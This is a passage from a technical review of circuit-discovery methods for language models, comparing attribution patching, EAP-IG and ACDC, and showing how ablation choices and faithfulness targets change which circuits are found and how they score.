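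A researcher can also set the cutoff as a minimum score. Syed and colleagues drew example circuits using minimum scores of 0.077 for IOI, 0.244 for Docstring and 0.009 for Greater-Than. The Greater-Than figure is a difference in probability, so it isn't comparable with the other two. But IOI and Docstring both use logit differences, and their minimum scores still differ by about a factor of three. A minimum score is no more likely than a value of τ to work across tasks.

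### Recovering the hand-found circuits

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, using the circuits found by hand as references. They plotted ROC curves for EAP, for ACDC with the task's score and for ACDC with KL divergence. EAP had the largest area under the curve on IOI and Greater-Than, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on Docstring. Averaged over the three tasks, EAP had the largest area.

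There was some earlier evidence for this. HISP, a baseline Conmy and colleagues used, has almost the same formula as EAP but applies it to nodes, and it had beaten ACDC on IOI when both used the logit difference.

The distributions of EAP's estimates help explain the results. The table gives the mean and standard deviation (SD) of the estimated change in each task's score, before taking absolute values.

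| Task | Reference edges, mean | Reference edges, SD | Other edges, mean | Other edges, SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | −0.0094 | 0.1403 | 0.0001 | 0.0083 |
| Greater-Than | 0.0087 | 0.0270 | 0.0000 | 0.0022 |
| Docstring | −0.6777 | 0.8054 | 0.0170 | 0.2127 |

On IOI, the estimates for reference edges are about 17 times as spread out as those for other edges. The ratio is about 12 on Greater-Than but only about 4 on Docstring, where EAP performed worse than ACDC. A smaller difference in spread makes it harder for a cutoff to separate the two groups.

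Even on IOI, no cutoff cleanly separates the reference edges from the rest. Syed and colleagues found only six edges outside the reference with estimates above 0.25 or below −0.25, so a minimum score of 0.25 would produce almost no false positives. But it would miss at least 68% of the reference edges, a bound that follows from their mean and standard deviation by Chebyshev's inequality.

The edges that remain at a strict cutoff probably come mostly from heads near the output. The estimates have a standard deviation of 0.28 for edges from the name movers, which copy the correct name to the output, and 0.39 for edges from the negative name movers. For edges from the heads that detect the repeated name and pass that information on, the standard deviations are only 0.05 to 0.10, with means close to zero. So a small EAP circuit could include the heads that write the answer but lack many of the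 connections that determine which name they write.

### Estimated and measured effects

Syed and colleagues also compared EAP's estimates with effects measured by activation patching on Docstring, whose model is small enough to test every edge directly. The fit was weak, and the estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27). They concluded from the slope of the line of best fit, 0.531, that EAP makes edges look about twice as important as they are.

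EAP's estimates were about the right size overall but often belonged to the wrong edges. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52, and a regression slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. The measured effects must have had almost the same standard deviation as the estimates (0.531/0.52 ≈ 1.02), so the slope of 0.531 doesn't show that EAP doubles every effect. Assigning effects to the wrong edges matters more for the circuit than a uniform doubling would, because doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

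However, EAP greatly overestimated the effect of some edges. Syed and colleagues took the edge with the highest estimate, an input to the key of a head in layer 1, and gradually changed its activation from the clean value to the corrupted one. The logit difference rose quickly, then levelled off. EAP uses only the initial slope, so its estimate was too high.

Suppose, for example, that moving a fraction λ of the way to the corrupted activation changes the metric by 2λ − λ². The initial slope is 2, so EAP predicts a change of 2, but the full patch (λ = 1) changes the metric by only 1. The metric followed the same concave shape for the other outliers that Syed and colleagues examined. All were edges from the model's embeddings, and the researchers suggest that a blend of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model.

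EAP can also miss an important edge. If the change were λ², the initial slope would be 0 and EAP would give the edge a score of 0, although patching it changes the metric by 1. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two classes of failure in attribution patching that produce such false negatives. Nanda considers false negatives much worse than false positives because he sees attribution patching as a way to find candidates for more rigorous tests. Those tests can rule out false positives, but a component that was never a candidate doesn't get tested.

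Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, added the next term of the Taylor expansion, which accounts for curvature, or how the slope changes as the activation changes. In the example above, this term is −1, which corrects the estimate from 2 to the true value of 1. They found that most of the error comes from curvature in how later parts of the network respond to the patch. Correcting only for the patched neuron's curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

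Zhang and Wang suggest using the ratio of the extra term's size to that of the original estimate as a warning sign, and correcting only the components for which this ratio is high. In the example, the ratio is 0.5. The researcher then has to choose a second cutoff, this one for the ratio.

### Running ACDC on the edges that EAP keeps

Because EAP is fast but imprecise, Syed and colleagues tried using it to narrow ACDC's search. They ran EAP on the Docstring task, then ran ACDC on the resulting circuit, varying the two cutoffs independently. The combination came closer to the reference circuit than EAP alone, and they recommend it for future work. Kramár and colleagues similarly propose attribution patching as a filter before activation patching.

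If EAP kept 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small, ACDC would have to test only those instead of all 32,491. But ACDC can't restore any edge that EAP has dropped, including both members of a redundant pair, so EAP's cutoff has to be lenient.

The evidence for combining EAP with ACDC is limited. It comes from one task, on which ACDC with KL divergence had already outperformed EAP. The combined method also had more chances to produce a circuit close to the reference, because it had two settings to vary and EAP alone had one. Syed and colleagues used the reference circuit to identify the best pairs of cutoffs, but a new task has no reference circuit.

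### What the area under the ROC curve hides

The area under a ROC curve averages performance over all cutoffs, including those that keep most of the network, but researchers want small circuits. In the IOI graph, 31,882 of the 32,923 edges are outside the reference, so a 5% false positive rate means about 1,594 wrong edges. Suppose a method ranked 1,594 wrong edges first and all 1,041 reference edges next. Its area would be 0.95, above ACDC's 0.869, yet its top 1,000 edges would include none from the reference.

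Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC at many thresholds and drew its curve through the best resulting circuits, leaving out any that another circuit beat on both true and false positives. This selection also improves the curve, but a researcher without a reference circuit can't tell which thresholds produce the circuits on it.

Syed and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of evaluation is impossible for tasks that nobody has yet analysed by hand. Errors in the hand-found circuits can also make the worse method score higher. If a reference circuit includes an unnecessary edge, a method loses credit for correctly leaving it out.

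A ROC curve also doesn't measure faithfulness, because drawing one doesn't involve running the circuit. It gives every reference edge equal weight, although losing one crucial edge can make the rest of a circuit useless. Hanna and colleagues found, for example, that the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP is often crucial.

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues tested the faithfulness of EAP's circuits directly. They used Greater-Than and IOI, the two tasks on which EAP had beaten ACDC in a 2023 comparison. For each task, they took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the circuit found by hand. Its faithfulness was 51% on Greater-Than and 0% on IOI.

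## Integrated gradients and faithfulness curves on six tasks

EAP can give an important edge a score of zero if the metric is flat at the clean input. Hanna and colleagues designed EAP-IG to fix this by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. They judged the circuits by faithfulness instead of relying on agreement with reference circuits found by hand, and drew faithfulness curves for six tasks.

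### Averaging the gradient along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, before circuit discovery, to measure how much each input feature, such as a pixel, contributes to a network's prediction. Their motivating example, a function that rises and then goes flat, applies equally well to an edge in a circuit.

Suppose an edge carries a single number z, and the metric is min(z, 1). The clean value of z is 2 and the corrupted value is 0. Patching the edge lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But the metric is flat at z = 2, so the gradient and the EAP score are both 0.

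EAP-IG with m = 5 takes the gradient at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so its average is 0.4. Multiplying this by the difference of 2 between the clean and corrupted values gives a score of 0.8, which is much closer to the true effect.

For an edge from node u to node v in a transformer, the estimate is

(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∂L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂(input of v)

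where the sum runs from k = 1 to m, and x and x′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. The method blends only the embeddings. The model then runs as usual on each blend, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all the edges at once. With m = 5, the value Hanna and colleagues use, this costs about as much as 16 forward passes per prompt pair, compared with four for EAP.

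More points make the average more accurate. In the example, m = 25 gives 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues describe using 20 to 300 gradient calls, so five points give only a coarse approximation, and the result depends on where they are placed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) runs the sum from k = 0 to m − 1, which includes the corrupted end of the path and leaves out the clean end. In the example with m = 5, this gives 1.2 instead of 0.8.

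Hanna and colleagues found that a simpler variant, which averages only the gradients at the clean and corrupted inputs, was also competitive. The improvement over EAP may therefore come more from using any gradient away from the clean input than from following the whole path.

With an exact integral, the contributions of all the input features add up to the total change in the output, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. EAP-IG's edge scores lack this property because the method multiplies the average gradient by the total change in u's output, which is exact only in special cases, such as when that output changes at a constant rate along the path. Suppose the output grows as λ², where λ runs from 0 at the corrupted input to 1 at the clean one, and the metric is the square of the output. The true effect is then 1, but EAP-IG's estimate approaches 0.67 as it uses more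 points.

### KL divergence and flat stretches

Unlike EAP, EAP-IG also works with KL divergence as its metric. The last of the five points is the clean input, where the gradient of the divergence is zero, so only the other four contribute.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) favors this version, arguing that researchers usually judge the finished circuit by KL divergence too, so the scores are based on the same quantity as the test. That argument doesn't apply to Hanna and colleagues' curves, which use each task's own metric.

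A straight path can also cross flat stretches. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, examined an edge on IOI and found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. An exact integral would correctly count these stretches as zero, because the metric doesn't change there. The problem is that only two of EAP-IG's five points lie well inside the steep part, where the metric does change.

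Zhang and colleagues' method, EAP-GP, chooses each new point on the integration path by taking a gradient step that brings the model's output closer to its output on the corrupted input. They report that it improves faithfulness by up to 17.7% across six tasks, compared with earlier gradient methods at the same circuit size.

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, got the opposite result on IOI, where EAP-GP's circuits were far less faithful than EAP-IG's. But Elimadi had no public code to work from, computed one shared path instead of one per node, and couldn't rule out a bug.

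### From scores to a circuit

Hanna and colleagues used the scores to build circuits of n edges, with n from 30 to 1,000, or up to 2,000 where a task needed it. In GPT-2 small, 30 to 2,000 edges is about 0.1% to 6% of the total. For each n, they ran the greedy search backwards from the logits, ranking edges by absolute score, until the circuit had n edges. They then deleted every node other than the input and the logits that had no incoming edges or no outgoing edges, along with its remaining edges. They repeated this until no such node remained.

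A graph with two paths shows how the greedy search differs from the plain top-n rule. Suppose the edges input→B and B→logits score 0.9 and 0.1, and the edges input→C and C→logits score 0.4 and 0.5. With n = 2, the plain rule keeps the two highest-scoring edges, input→B and C→logits. These don't connect, so the clean-up deletes both. The greedy search picks C→logits and then input→C, which form a complete path.

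The greedy search can miss a strong edge when a weak one lies between it and the output. It can't reach the edge that scores 0.9 until it has accepted the one that scores 0.1. If n = 3, the search adds the 0.1 edge and then stops, and the clean-up removes that edge because B still has no input.

Elimadi rebuilt circuits with a greedy search of this kind and found it improved the faithfulness curves for both EAP-IG and EAP-GP. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, replaced the greedy search with integer linear programming, which finds the connected set of at most n edges with the highest total score.

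The totals were much higher than the greedy search's, but faithfulness barely improved. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the area between the faithfulness curve and a perfect score of 1 fell only from 0.0411 to 0.0370. Since a much better solution to the selection problem hardly helped, the scores themselves are probably the bottleneck, as Nikankin and colleagues suggest.

### Absolute and signed scores

A ranking by signed score would drop edges that lower the model's performance, and the resulting circuit could outperform the model. Hanna and colleagues' greedy search uses absolute scores, so, like EAP, it can keep components such as the negative name movers, which are part of the model's behaviour.

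But ranking edges by absolute score can fill a small circuit with harmful ones. Elimadi measured EAP-IG circuits on IOI in a further-trained copy of GPT-2 small, using plain top-n selection. All the circuits with 64 edges or fewer had negative faithfulness, meaning they did worse on the task than a model running entirely on corrupted activations. The 32-edge circuit scored −1.08. Elimadi tentatively blames the absolute ranking but didn't test a signed one.

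As a compromise, Nikankin and colleagues reserved a minimum share of the circuit for the most helpful edges and filled the rest by absolute score. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this nearly halved the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, from 0.0411 to 0.0221. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, a newer model, the area grew slightly, from 0.1403 to 0.1484.

These figures come from the same validation data used to choose the share, and the best share differed between models and tasks. Combining the compromise with integer programming improved the result on the test data for IOI in GPT-2 small only slightly, from 0.0308 to 0.0294. Any rule that relies on signs also depends on those signs being stable, and about 9% of edges in that setting changed sign between samples of the data.

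### Why 85%?

Hanna and colleagues give no reason for setting their target at 85% faithfulness with 1–2% of the edges, and what it takes to meet that target varies by task.

On IOI, a circuit with 85% faithfulness has a logit difference of about 3.23, so it favors the correct name by about 25 to 1, compared with the model's 45 to 1. On subject–verb agreement, a circuit with 85% faithfulness scores 0.112, only 70% of the model's 0.16. The target is more lenient there because the corrupted run favors the opposite answer.

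The hand-found IOI circuit, which much of the field uses as its reference, would also fail the 85% rule if it were applied strictly. Conmy and colleagues measured the circuit's logit difference at 79% of the model's.

A better justification might be that the faithfulness curve flattens at roughly 85%, so a higher target would require many more edges for little gain. We can check this against Elimadi's results, which compare two copies of GPT-2 small, one with standard further training and one with adversarial training, which exposes the model to small disturbances designed to increase its errors. The table lists the smallest tested circuit that reached each target on IOI.

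| Faithfulness target | Edges, standard training | Edges, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

For the standard model, a target of 85% faithfulness sits just below the point where the number of edges needed rises steeply. Going from 1,000 edges to 4,000 raises faithfulness only from 87% to 90%, and reaching 95% takes about half the network. For the adversarially trained model, the same reasoning would support a target of 90% or even 95%. Where the curve flattens depends on the model, so it can't justify a single target for every experiment.

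Which model appears simpler also depends on the target. At 70% the standard model has the smaller circuit, at 85% the two are equal, and at 95% the adversarially trained model needs an eighth as many edges. Elimadi tested only a coarse set of sizes, so the tie at 1,000 edges means only that both models reach 85% between 512 and 1,000 edges. The gaps at 90% and 95% are too large to be caused by the spacing between sizes, and they appeared again when Elimadi trained a second pair of models on different text.

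A larger circuit can be less faithful than a smaller one, so reaching a target at one size doesn't guarantee reaching it at every larger size. The adversarially trained model's IOI circuit scores 0.97 with 2,000 edges but 0.92 with 4,000. On Greater-Than, the standard model's circuit falls from 0.94 to 0.87 over the same range. The added edges can include harmful ones, or ones that help only in combination with edges still missing. "The smallest circuit that is at least 85% faithful" may therefore qualify only because the curve happens to peak near that size, especially if a researcher tests many sizes.

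### The curves for GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues' six tasks include IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement. In Capital-Country, the model has to name the country of a given capital. In Hypernymy, it has to name the category that something belongs to, such as "gems" for diamonds. Gender-Bias concerns which pronoun the model chooses for a person whose occupation the prompt mentions.

On Greater-Than and Capital-Country, EAP-IG's circuits were clearly more faithful than EAP's at the same size. EAP had already beaten ACDC on Greater-Than at recovering the edges researchers had found by hand, so it evidently ranked many of the right edges highly but missed some that the circuit needed.

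IOI was harder for the gradient-based approach, whose circuits levelled off near 0.6 faithfulness, while circuits built from exact activation-patching scores rose above 0.8. Activation patching also tests one edge at a time, so it misses redundant edges just as a gradient does. The gap between 0.6 and 0.8 therefore points to errors in the gradient estimates, while the remaining gap to 1 may come more from interactions between edges.

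The plateau isn't a fixed limit on gradient-based rankings for this task, since Elimadi's EAP-IG circuits reached 0.73 with 512 edges and 0.87 with 1,000. Elimadi's experiment used a model that had been trained further, and its corrupted prompts swapped the two names, whereas Hanna and colleagues replaced the repeated name with a third one. Either difference could change both the scores and what zero faithfulness means, so the two curves don't show that one implementation is better.

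On subject–verb agreement, the edges EAP selected at n = 100 and n = 200 formed no complete path from the input to the logits, so the clean-up step deleted them all. An empty circuit gives the same output as the corrupted run, so its faithfulness is 0.

At n = 1,000, EAP's circuit had 807 edges left after the clean-up. The other 193 couldn't affect the result, so comparing methods by n would make the circuit look about a quarter larger than it is. Plotting the curve against the number of remaining edges avoids this. It doesn't help at n = 100 and n = 200, where a researcher who wanted a circuit of that size would have received an empty circuit.

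For Hypernymy, Hanna and colleagues extended the curve to n = 2,000, which is about 6% of the edges in GPT-2 small and three times the upper end of their target range. The model may use many more connections for this task than for IOI or Greater-Than, or the scores may rank the important edges too low. Faithfulness curves alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because both produce a curve that rises slowly.

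### Overlap and faithfulness across tasks

Researchers often compare circuits from different tasks to see whether a model reuses the same mechanism, usually by counting shared nodes or edges. Hanna and colleagues compared these counts with a more direct test, running the circuit for one task on another task's prompts and measuring its faithfulness. If a circuit found for task A also performs task B, it must contain enough of whatever the model uses for B.

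Overlap and cross-task faithfulness largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.86 when Hanna and colleagues counted nodes and 0.83 when they counted edges. The six tasks give 30 ordered pairs, but each circuit appears in ten of them, so these correlations are weaker evidence than 30 independent comparisons would be.

Node overlap could still be misleading for individual pairs of circuits. In one pair with an overlap of 0.58, the first circuit was 61% faithful on the second's task, but the second was only 20% faithful on the first's. Overlap is symmetric, so it can't capture this difference.

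Suppose circuit A has 100 nodes and circuit B has 58, all of them in A. Their Jaccard index is 0.58. A has every node required for B's task, but B lacks 42 of A's nodes, and losing even one of those could prevent the model from performing A's task.

Node overlap can also be high by chance, because only 157 nodes in GPT-2 small can send information and a circuit of several hundred edges can touch most of them. Two circuits that each contained a random 73% of the nodes would have an average index of about 0.57. Two random selections of 2% of the edges would have an index of only about 0.01, so an edge overlap of 0.58 would be far stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the same node overlap.

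Hanna and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare mechanisms by faithfulness instead of overlap. Cross-task scores still depend on each task's baselines, and a score of 0.61 on subject–verb agreement would indicate only a slight preference for the right answer.

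## One circuit scored under different ablations

Setting a target such as 85% faithfulness means assuming that a circuit has a single faithfulness score. Miller and colleagues checked this by rescoring other researchers' published circuits, changing only the test. The published score for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small was 87%. Other reasonable versions of the test gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

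### Six choices in one test

Miller and colleagues describe a test by six choices:

- **Granularity:** the units in the graph, such as layers, attention heads or neurons.
- **Component:** whether the researcher ablates nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output.
- **Value:** what replaces the activation, such as zeros, a mean or the activation from a corrupted input.
- **Token positions:** whether the test treats all positions in the prompt alike or follows the positions that the circuit specifies.
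- **Direction:** whether corrupted activations go into a clean run or clean activations go into a corrupted one.
- **Set:** whether the researcher ablates the circuit or everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made all six choices in the same way.

What counts as success depends on which components are ablated and whether the run starts from a clean or corrupted prompt. On a clean prompt, ablating everything outside the circuit should preserve performance, and ablating the circuit itself should destroy it. Another test patches the circuit's clean activations into a corrupted run and checks whether performance returns. Clean information can then travel along edges outside the circuit, so a good result is weaker evidence for the circuit's own edges.

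### The IOI circuit retested

Wang and colleagues got 87% by mean-ablating the heads outside the circuit and keeping each circuit head only at the token positions where they had identified a function for it. Their score was the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. Unlike normalised faithfulness, this score doesn't subtract the corrupted run's logit difference, but on IOI that difference is close to 0.

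Miller and colleagues varied the test in several ways:

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at the specified positions |
| Use activations from corrupted prompts instead of means | Lower |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Compute the means from more sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

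The first change matters because Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. When two heads are in the circuit but the connection between them isn't, an edge test ablates that connection and a node test leaves it intact. The edge test therefore removes more of the model, yet the score went up, so on balance the extra connections must weaken the preference for the correct name. Miller and colleagues find the high score concerning because an edge test at the specified positions is the closest match to the original hypothesis.

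The effects of corrupted activations and of the averaging set probably have the same cause. An average over many sentences retains little about the names in any one of them, but an average over a few is still biased towards particular names. A corrupted activation comes from a single sentence, so it is more strongly biased. Wang and colleagues used about seven sentences per template, and a larger set would have raised their 87%.

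The order of averaging can change the faithfulness score even when every activation stays the same. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The circuit's average is 2 and the model's is 2.25, so the ratio of the averages is 89%. But the circuit recovers 75% on the first prompt and 200% on the second, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages. Averaging the percentages gives great weight to prompts where the model's logit difference is close to zero.

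Dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's also produces extreme values when the model's is close to zero. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit recovers 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, which are better evidence that the formula is unstable than that the circuit is unusual.

A few outliers can't explain the spread among ordinary prompts, because the middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. When A is the correct answer, prompts with the names in the order B, A, B also scored consistently higher than those with the order A, B, B. An average near 100% can therefore combine prompts on which the circuit scores above 100% with others on which it scores below. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

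### The effects on two other circuits

The directions in the table don't hold for every circuit. Miller and colleagues found that following a circuit's token positions raised its score on IOI but greatly reduced it on the Docstring task. They take the low Docstring scores as a sign that the circuit performs significant computation at positions its discoverers hadn't included.

Hanna and colleagues ablated edges using corrupted inputs and expected mean ablation to give similar results. The IOI results partly support this expectation, because the difference between the two methods was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges. On Docstring, however, the edge-level circuit did significantly better under mean ablation.

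The choice of ablation greatly changed the score of a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Under corrupted-input ablation, the circuit never gave the right sport. Each corrupted prompt named an athlete from a different sport, so the replacement activations favoured a specific wrong answer. With every activation ablated, the model scored 0% under corrupted-input ablation and about 33%, or chance, under mean ablation, so the baseline changed as well as the circuit's score. Miller and colleagues note that this doesn't refute the original work, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate a complete circuit.

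### Removing information and adding it

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing an activation can hurt performance. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing adds misleading information, so that later components respond as if to a different prompt or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. The athlete result looks like spoofing, since the replacement activations encoded the wrong sport.

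To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace each activation with a constant fitted to minimise the loss, meaning the difference between the ablated model's predictions and the full model's. They call this optimal ablation. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can give a lower expected loss, because it must be either a constant or a random choice among constants.

They then ablated the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time on IOI. For the median component, optimal ablation raised the loss by 11.1% as much as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as substituting the activation from another prompt. Most of the damage measured with the three older methods therefore came from the replacement value, not from the missing information.

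The choice of ablation method also changes which components look important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which uses a matched prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. A cutoff that keeps the top 20 components could therefore select different components under each method.

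Matched prompts also have a weakness, because they preserve everything the two prompts share. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a task in which both prompts in a pair contain the same variable name, but the name differs between pairs. Patching leaves the name in place, so a circuit can score well without the components that copy it to the final token. Averaging over many pairs removes the name, so the circuit needs those components. Good scores were much easier to get with patching, but the circuits were less complete.

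On IOI, by contrast, mean ablation gave higher scores. Miller and colleagues drew the names in their corrupted sentences independently of those in the clean sentences, so the corrupted activations introduced unrelated names. Which method is stricter depends on what the corrupted prompts have in common with the clean ones.

### A toy model with two correct circuits

In a trained model, it's hard to tell whether a low score reflects a bad circuit or a bad test, so Miller and colleagues returned to the compiled tracr models. One of these models computes proportions. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are x's. For the string y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4.

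The first MLP marks each x with a 1 and every other character with a 0. An attention head in the second layer then averages the marks up to the current position. The head uses the positional encoding, the part of the input that records each token's position, to distinguish earlier positions from later ones. The encoding reaches the head through a direct edge from the input, and the model uses nothing else that this edge carries.

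Suppose a researcher ablates that edge using the corrupted string z, w, w, y, x. The third token changes from z to w, but its position, and therefore its positional encoding, stays the same. The head still receives all the information it uses, so the output doesn't change, and the edge is unnecessary under corrupted-input ablation.

Zero ablation erases everything on the edge, including the positional encoding. Without that encoding, the head can no longer select which positions to average over, so the edge must be included in the circuit. The same model and prompts therefore have two correct circuits, one with this edge and one without it.

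Conmy and colleagues had used the zero-ablation circuit as their reference, although all three discovery methods they tested used or approximated corrupted-input ablation. A method therefore scored lower for correctly leaving out an edge that only zero ablation requires. When Miller and colleagues changed the reference to the edges that corrupted-input ablation requires, ACDC, SP and HISP all recovered it perfectly, including on the list-reversing model.

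Miller and colleagues also changed SP and HISP to score edges instead of nodes, so the new reference accounts for only part of their improvement. ACDC already tested edges, so its result is the clearest evidence that the mismatch in ablation was the problem. Perfect recovery is also easier in a compiled model, where many edges have exactly no effect. In a trained model, most edges have some small effect, so a cutoff is still needed to separate small effects from negligible ones.

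### A faithfulness target under different ablations

One selection rule takes the smallest circuit that is at least 85% faithful. In the toy model, the circuit without the positional edge is already perfectly faithful under corrupted-input ablation, so the rule does not add that edge. Under zero ablation, the same circuit averages over the wrong positions. If that lowers its faithfulness below 85%, the rule has to add the edge.

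The selected circuits can differ in size by much more than one edge. Suppose one ranking yields circuits of 400, 800 and 1,600 edges, which score 0.86, 0.93 and 0.97 under corrupted-input ablation but 0.40, 0.65 and 0.88 under zero ablation. With the same target, the rule selects the 400-edge circuit under corrupted-input ablation and the 1,600-edge circuit under zero ablation. Circuit size also depends on the ablation when τ is fixed. The ACDC circuits that Chen and colleagues found were about six times as large under zero ablation.

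A minimum score also accepts circuits that overshoot the model's logit difference. The edge-level IOI circuit, with a median well over 100%, would pass an 85% minimum by a wider margin than the original 87% did, even though it matches the model less closely.

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits. They used EAP-IG to find an IOI circuit in Llama-3.2-1B that keeps 371 of the model's 528 heads and MLPs. The circuit scored 1.000 in one test and 0.346 in the other.

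Both scores are normalised faithfulness, with the same clean and corrupted baselines. The tests differ only in how they produce the circuit's result:

- In the patching test, the model runs on a clean prompt while the edges outside the circuit carry activations from the corrupted run.
- In the ablation test, the model runs on a clean prompt while the components outside the circuit output zeros.

The full model's logit difference was 1.69, and the corrupted run's was close to 0. A score of 0.346 therefore means a logit difference of about 0.6. The circuit favours the correct name by about 1.8 to 1, compared with 5.4 to 1 for the full model.

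The second score still uses the corrupted run as its zero point. But an empty circuit in this test is a model with everything set to zero, which may behave differently from the corrupted run. An empty circuit therefore may not score 0, and negative scores are possible.

Seth and colleagues repeated the comparison on six models and two tasks, always keeping about 70% of the components:

| Model | IOI, patching | IOI, zero ablation | Greater-Than, patching | Greater-Than, zero ablation |
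|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0.973 | 0.700 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.914 | 0.542 | 0.978 | 0.805 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.000 | 0.346 | 1.000 | 0.654 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.000 | 0.244 | 0.951 | 0.858 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.000 | 0.799 | 0.995 | 0.961 |
| Phi-2 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.907 |

All twelve circuits pass an 85% target under patching, but only four pass under zero ablation. A researcher using the patching test could try smaller circuits in every case, while one using zero ablation would have to enlarge eight of them. The choice of ablation can also change how models rank. On IOI, Phi-2 has the second-lowest score under patching but the highest under zero ablation.

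The ranking of discovery methods can also change with the ablation. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP-GP scored 1.000 under patching and 0.217 under zero ablation. CD-T, which traces the relevant part of each activation forward without using gradients, scored 0.894 under patching and 1.000 under zero ablation. These figures come from a single random seed, so small differences between methods mean little, but the gap under zero ablation is large.

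The most extreme case is a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It scored 0.854 under patching, just enough to meet an 85% target. Under zero ablation it scored −2.61, and the isolated circuit was more likely to answer harmful requests with "Yes" than with "No".

These low scores may mean that the circuits lack important components, but zero ablation could also disrupt the components that remain by giving them inputs unlike any they received in training. Running the same circuits with mean ablation would help separate the two explanations. CircuitKIT supports mean ablation, but the published comparison uses only zero ablation.

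High scores under zero ablation can also be misleading. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that in a Llama-3B model, a comparison set of heads retained more accuracy than the proposed circuit on several languages, although removing the comparison set did much less damage than removing the circuit. Zeroing the other heads may have improved the comparison set's accuracy by removing interference.

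Some results depend less on the ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* ablated the circuits themselves and measured how much accuracy the models lost. For circuits made of heads and MLPs, the losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 across pairs of tasks. Removing important components tends to break a task whatever replaces them, but a task stays intact only if every replacement is harmless.

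### The ablation as part of the task

Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation is part of the definition of the task, so a score that changes this much with the ablation is not arbitrary. Zero ablation is the right choice for a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name. A researcher who takes that prediction as given, and wants only the mechanism that selects between the names, should use mean ablation. The two circuits include different mechanisms, so there is no reason to expect them to have the same size or score.

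For mean ablation, the definition must also specify the reference set. Averaging over IOI-like sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, but averaging over ordinary web text would erase most of it, so the circuit would have to supply it.

Li and Janson disagree that the choice is so open. They argue that a component's importance is the performance the model loses without that component's information, and that optimal ablation is the uniquely correct way to measure this. However, the constants it uses are fitted to the task's own prompts, so they can preserve whatever those prompts have in common. A researcher who wants to include the decision to output a name would still need a different set of prompts.

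The reply also doesn't justify every choice in the IOI experiments. Averaging activations over a hundred sentences instead of seven gives a better estimate of the mean but doesn't change the task, and neither does the order of averaging. Miller and colleagues accept that the test should match how the circuit is specified, so a circuit specified by edges needs an edge test, and one specified at particular token positions needs a test at those positions.

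A circuit's intended use can help determine which ablation to score it with. Seth and colleagues used circuit scores to decide which parts of two models to store at higher precision when compressing the rest. Across nine selection methods, scores under zero ablation correlated with how much accuracy the compressed models kept (0.73), while the correlation for patching scores was 0.23 and not statistically significant. They suggest that compression errors resemble zeroed activations more than swapped ones.

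When a circuit has no single intended use, a researcher can report several tests of it. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this for fixed sets of heads, measuring their effects under removal and under patching in both directions. A circuit would then have to meet the faithfulness target on every test, and the smallest circuit that does so would usually be larger than the smallest that meets it on any one test.

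## Scoring many circuit sizes and replacing the hand-set cutoff

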